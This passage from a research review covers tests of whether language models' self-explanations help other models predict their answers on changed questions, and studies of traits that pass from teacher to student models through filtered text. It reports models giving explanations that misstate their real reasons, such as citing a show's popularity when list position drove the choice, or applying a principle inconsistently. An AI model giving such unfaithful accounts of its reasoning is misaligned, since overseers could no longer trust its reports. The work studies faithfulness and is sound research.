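Shared initialization is therefore not necessary, but the effect was far stronger between copies of the same model. In a second model family, OLMo, using the same model still gave an advantage over sharing nothing, but sharing only the starting weights did not.

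Part of the signal was how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

A preference for wolves is very different from a rule for making decisions. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to simulatability. The researchers taught a language model, the teacher, an arbitrary function that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered unrelated questions, and the researchers removed anything that contained digits or words from the task. They trained a student from the same base model on the remaining text and the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word fragments.

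The student's answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers accounted for none of the variation, so the useful signal for this function was in the probabilities.

Plain text was enough to improve a skill the student already partly had. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%.

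These experiments show that a text's meaning is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. None of them used restated verdicts as training text, so how much a student could learn from the wording of a restatement is still unknown from this work. An experimenter who wants an explanation with no information beyond the decision should therefore produce it with a fixed rule, as Pruthi and colleagues did with their trivial highlighting, rather than ask the teacher to write it.

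## Language models explaining themselves, tested on changed questions

Language models usually explain their answers in their own words, so no fixed rule determines what an explanation contains. An explanation might give the real reason for an answer or only restate the answer at greater length. Researchers now often test such explanations with counterfactual simulation.

The student sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a changed question. Suppose the model says yes when asked whether eagles can fly. If it explains that "all birds can fly", the student should expect it to say yes about penguins too. The explanation "eagles are able to fly" would tell the student nothing new, because it only repeats the answer the student has already seen.

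Let x be the first question, y the teacher's answer, e its explanation and x′ the changed question. The information that e gives an ideal student about the teacher's new answer is

I(F(x′); e | x, y, x′)

This is zero for an explanation that only restates y, because the student sees y in both versions of the test. Leaking y therefore doesn't improve an explanation's score either.

A positive gain is harder to interpret, because real students may react to the mere presence of an explanation, or may learn about birds from it rather than about the teacher.

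### Early tests

The eagle example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People read each explanation and decided whether it implied an answer to a changed question. The researchers dropped the questions for which the explanation implied no answer. On the rest, they measured precision, the share for which the model gave the implied answer.

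Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no.

As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But they had no group of students without explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills and colleagues released the same year, included that control. Averaged over its topics, none of the explanation methods did better than the control.

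### Gains over seeing only the answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a much more encouraging result. They asked 18 language models to judge from short descriptions, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In most of their datasets, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. They used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, with five other language models as students.

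Their score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the students' simulation accuracies with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The largest possible rise was 28.8 points, so the score is about 36%.

Explanations helped students predict all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalizing:

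| Teacher | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Some of the students' remaining errors were unavoidable because the teachers didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even so, a student that knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would score 77.8%, more than twice the score achieved with the explanations.

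Some explanations also failed in ways the averages don't show. On moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, Gemma 3 12B's explanations lowered the students' accuracy, giving a score of −30.4%. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. For the models the researchers examined most closely, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five students to the wrong prediction.

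Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the student saw the changed question but not the teacher's first answer. The gain was then largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which has the lowest score in the table. This model gave nearly the same answer to every case in a dataset, so its first answer predicted its next one well. A restatement of that answer would also look useful against this baseline.

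### Why students change their predictions

Even with the right baseline, some of the gain may come from correcting students' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When the teacher's answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B, as a student, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%.

If the teachers kept their first answer on two-thirds of the pairs, for example, this correction would account for at least three-quarters of each student's gain. Explanations could cause it by showing that the changed feature didn't matter. But a sentence that only repeated the first answer might also make a student less likely to predict a change. The main comparisons don't include such a sentence, so they don't show how much of the correction required real reasons.

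Students can also become more willing to guess. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, with GPT-3.5 as a weaker student and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average for the weaker student and 15 for the stronger. It made little difference whether the teacher wrote its explanation before or after answering.

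However, students could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. In one typical setting, GPT-4 was the teacher and also wrote the changed questions. The weaker student's results were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy if declining counts as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |

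The overall rise of 33 points comes mostly from the student guessing more often. If we replace each refusal with a coin toss, expected accuracy rises only about 16 points, from 69.3% to 85.0%. If the student would have answered 84.3% of the declined questions correctly, the explanation would add even less. An explanation can therefore produce a large gain on this measure by making the student more confident.

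Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who had to choose yes or no every time. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The researchers note that the study was small, so the two-point rise in accuracy is weak evidence of a benefit. Confidence rose much more than the gain in accuracy justified. Participants sometimes relied on a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer.

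Explanations usually made the language-model students less likely to repeat the teacher's first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. Merely reminding students of the first answer should make them more likely to repeat it. The content of the explanations therefore probably had some influence on what students predicted, as well as on how often they guessed.

### Information about the task or about the teacher

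An explanation can help the student by giving facts about the subject. Suppose a model's output is that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, with the explanation that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. A student who didn't know these figures can now better predict the model's answer to whether a monkey would live to 50, but an encyclopedia would have helped just as much.

This explanation isn't a restatement, because the admissions clerk would have needed to know something about monkeys to write it. But it may contain no information specific to this teacher. To separate such information from general knowledge of the subject, one can replace the teacher's explanation with another model's.

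Mayne and colleagues did this with models from different companies or families that had given the same answer to the first question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth, exchanged chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning models write before answering. Its three teachers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The student was GPT-5 mini, and the paper scored it by exact match, the share of its predictions that match the teacher's answer, ignoring minor formatting differences.

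Llama 3's reasoning raised exact match by 24.0 points when the student had to predict Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it had to predict the other two models. These figures concern different teachers, however, and one teacher may be easier to predict than another. It is fairer to keep the teacher fixed and change the source of the explanation:

| Teacher | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from other models' explanations |
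|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 points | 20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 points | 16.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 points | 21.0 points |
| Qwen 3 family | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 family | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 family | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 family | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 family | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The first three rows are gains in exact match from the reasoning experiment, and the rest are normalized gains from Mayne and colleagues' experiment. In every row, other models' explanations produce 87% to 95% of the gain.

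Mayne and colleagues interpret the rest as evidence of self-knowledge. The own-explanation advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and statistically significant for all five model families. A model could get some of this advantage from reading back its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write any reasoning before they answer.

One example shows how a model's own explanation can help students more than another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short tenure, while Claude mentioned low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had more education and a longer tenure, and the models disagreed. All five students predicted correctly with the explanation from the model they were predicting and incorrectly with the other model's.

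The other nine-tenths of the gain may include information about the model as well as the task. Language models learn from similar text, and two that give the same answer often do so for similar reasons. A student can therefore learn something about one model from an explanation written by another that had no access to it.

### A sentence from a passage the student can't see

In the Wikipedia experiment, explanations may have helped simply by quoting a passage the student might not have had. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The teachers read the passage. According to the paper's general description, the student also receives it, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, where applicable, the explanation.

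An example in the paper fits this account. The changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the student predicted 1890. The teacher's reasoning was that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, which anyone with the passage could have discovered. Given this reasoning, the student correctly predicted that the teacher would find the question unanswerable.

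The paper compared chain of thought with explanations written after the answer and with two kinds of attribution, which named the most important sentence or the most important word in the passage. It then repeated the comparison with trained students, following the protocol of Pruthi and colleagues. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, learned to reproduce the teacher's answers. A second copy also learned to write the teacher's explanations. Both copies then answered new questions with the passage in front of them but without any explanation from the teacher. The table gives the gain in exact match, in points:

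| Explanation | Llama 3, in the prompt | Llama 3, in training | Mistral, in the prompt | Mistral, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

The results of the two tests differ most for the important sentence. It was the second most useful explanation in the prompt but did not help in training. It may have helped in the prompt mainly by supplying text from the passage, which the trained student could read for itself. The student may also have learned to name important sentences without learning to use them in its answers.

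Extra text alone doesn't explain the whole gain for the student that reads explanations in its prompt. A randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised its score for Llama 3 by only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence that mattered most to the teacher. But that sentence is also likely to be more relevant to a related question, so this comparison doesn't separate learning about the teacher from getting help with the task either. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain for Llama 3 fell to 1.7 points. With DeepSeek-R1 as the student, even the original sentence raised the score by only 3.9 points, while chain of thought raised it by 17.9.

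Chain of thought was the only type of explanation that brought clear gains for both teachers in both tests. For Mistral, explanations written after the answer did slightly better than chain of thought in training but far worse in the prompt. Training on chain of thought may help because a small model that learns to reason through a passage gets better at reading comprehension, which would make it agree more with any competent teacher, not just this one. Training the student on the same answers with another model's reasoning would show how much of the gain depends on the teacher.

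Reasoning that comes before an answer can also be less useful to students than a short explanation meant for the user. Mayne and colleagues found this in their experiments with Qwen 3. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, so the useful part of the reasoning may have been harder to find. In the Wikipedia experiment, the chains of thought averaged only 31 to 36 words.

### Surprising behavior in real conversations

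Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of unplanned behavior. Their system, CHIVE, gives a language model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for surprising responses. A second model then investigates each one by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and checking whether the behavior becomes more or less common.

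In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. The function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to assume a range that the code didn't produce.

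The student reads the whole conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, then judges whether the claim is true. True claims are about edits that changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false claims are about edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

For this test, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own surprising behavior. Five student models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with these explanations than with the conversation alone.

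The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 access to three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none improved its predictions. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior but almost never connected them. The output of one tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Without that connection, the student can still be left guessing whether the behavior depends on that part of the prompt.

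### Training models to give better explanations

The researchers then trained both Qwen models to write explanations like the investigator's, which list causes and the experiments that support them. The new explanations helped the weaker students but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the explanations' confident, specific predictions, which were often wrong. A strong student could already predict fairly well from the conversation, so it had more accuracy to lose by believing them.

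A separate test of the same models shows how an explanation can become more specific without becoming more informative. Users described a personal conflict, gave their own opinion of who was at fault and asked for the model's verdict. In half of the cases the user's opinion had changed the verdict, and in the other half it had made little difference. The researchers asked each model why it had reached its verdict and counted how often it cited the user's opinion:

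| Model | When the opinion mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model went from almost never citing the opinion to nearly always citing it. The opinion mattered in half the cases, so learning whether it mattered in a given case would provide 1 bit of information. Based on these rates, knowing whether the model cited the opinion provides about 0.0005 bits for the smaller trained model and 0.07 bits for the larger. The smaller model's explanation names a specific cause, but the model gives that explanation almost equally often whether or not the opinion mattered.

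Instead of imitating an investigator's reports, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model directly on whether its reasoning helps a student. In their main setting, they plant a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The changed question is the same one without the cue. Training repeats these steps:

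1. The teacher answers both versions of the question.
2. A student reads the version with the cue, along with the teacher's reasoning and answer, and predicts the teacher's answer to the other version.
3. If the student is wrong, the teacher rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the student gets it right.
4. The teacher trains to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

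A second student sees the first answer but not the reasoning. Hase and Potts weight training examples by whether the reasoning helped or misled the first student relative to the second.

They don't train the teacher to ignore the professor. It may keep following the cue as long as its reasoning reveals this. To measure the result, they use

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

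If the reasoning attributes the answer to the cue every time and the student believes it, the second share is zero and so is G. G is also zero if the reasoning never mentions the cue, because the first share is then zero. The smaller Qwen model's explanations would therefore score badly on this measure both before and after Karvonen and colleagues' training.

Training raised G by 35 points, but the improvement didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. Hase and Potts also used more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking the same question about something else. They selected questions for which the student and teacher disagreed about the right answer, so the student couldn't succeed by answering them itself. On these questions, training raised simulation accuracy by only 2 points.

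### Why the results conflict

Mayne and colleagues found clear gains and Karvonen and colleagues found none, probably mainly because the tasks differed. Qwen 3 8B was a teacher in both studies, and its explanations raised students' accuracy by about 8 points on the short descriptions in the first but didn't help on the real conversations in the second. Qwen also reasoned before answering only in the first study, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Gemma 3 models had some of the highest gains in that study without reasoning first.

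A patient's description contains perhaps nine features, and at most two change, so an explanation that names the three most important features has a good chance of covering the change. But in a long conversation, almost any phrase might have caused the behavior. CHIVE also selects behavior because it is surprising, and a model may be especially poor at explaining its own mistakes and quirks. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

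An explanation also has less to add in the conversations, because CHIVE's students saw the teacher's full response, which may already show how the teacher interpreted the prompt. Mayne and colleagues' students saw only a one-word verdict.

Differences between students explain less of the conflict. Every student in Mayne and colleagues' study gained on average, though the stronger ones gained less (4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11.9 for Qwen 3 32B). In the study of real conversations, the untrained models' explanations didn't help even Gemma 3 12B. That student is smaller than any Gemma student in Mayne and colleagues' study, so a strong student's high starting accuracy can't explain why it didn't improve.

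Confidently stated false details explain why training made things worse for strong students, but they don't explain as well why there was no gain before training. Misleading explanations were also common on the short descriptions, but the helpful ones outweighed them there.

Hase and Potts's results also suggest that the task matters. With a planted cue, the reasoning has to convey only whether one known sentence mattered, whereas with a general change it has to convey how the teacher would handle a new question. The same training method achieved little on general changes. The improvements of 35 and 2 points use different measures, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is in the expected direction.

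The studies' findings on self-knowledge also differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behavior and each other's, giving both models the same examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared what students learned from explanations and didn't train the teachers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on such varied tasks, a model may need more examples to learn the teacher's general habits before any private knowledge of itself can help.
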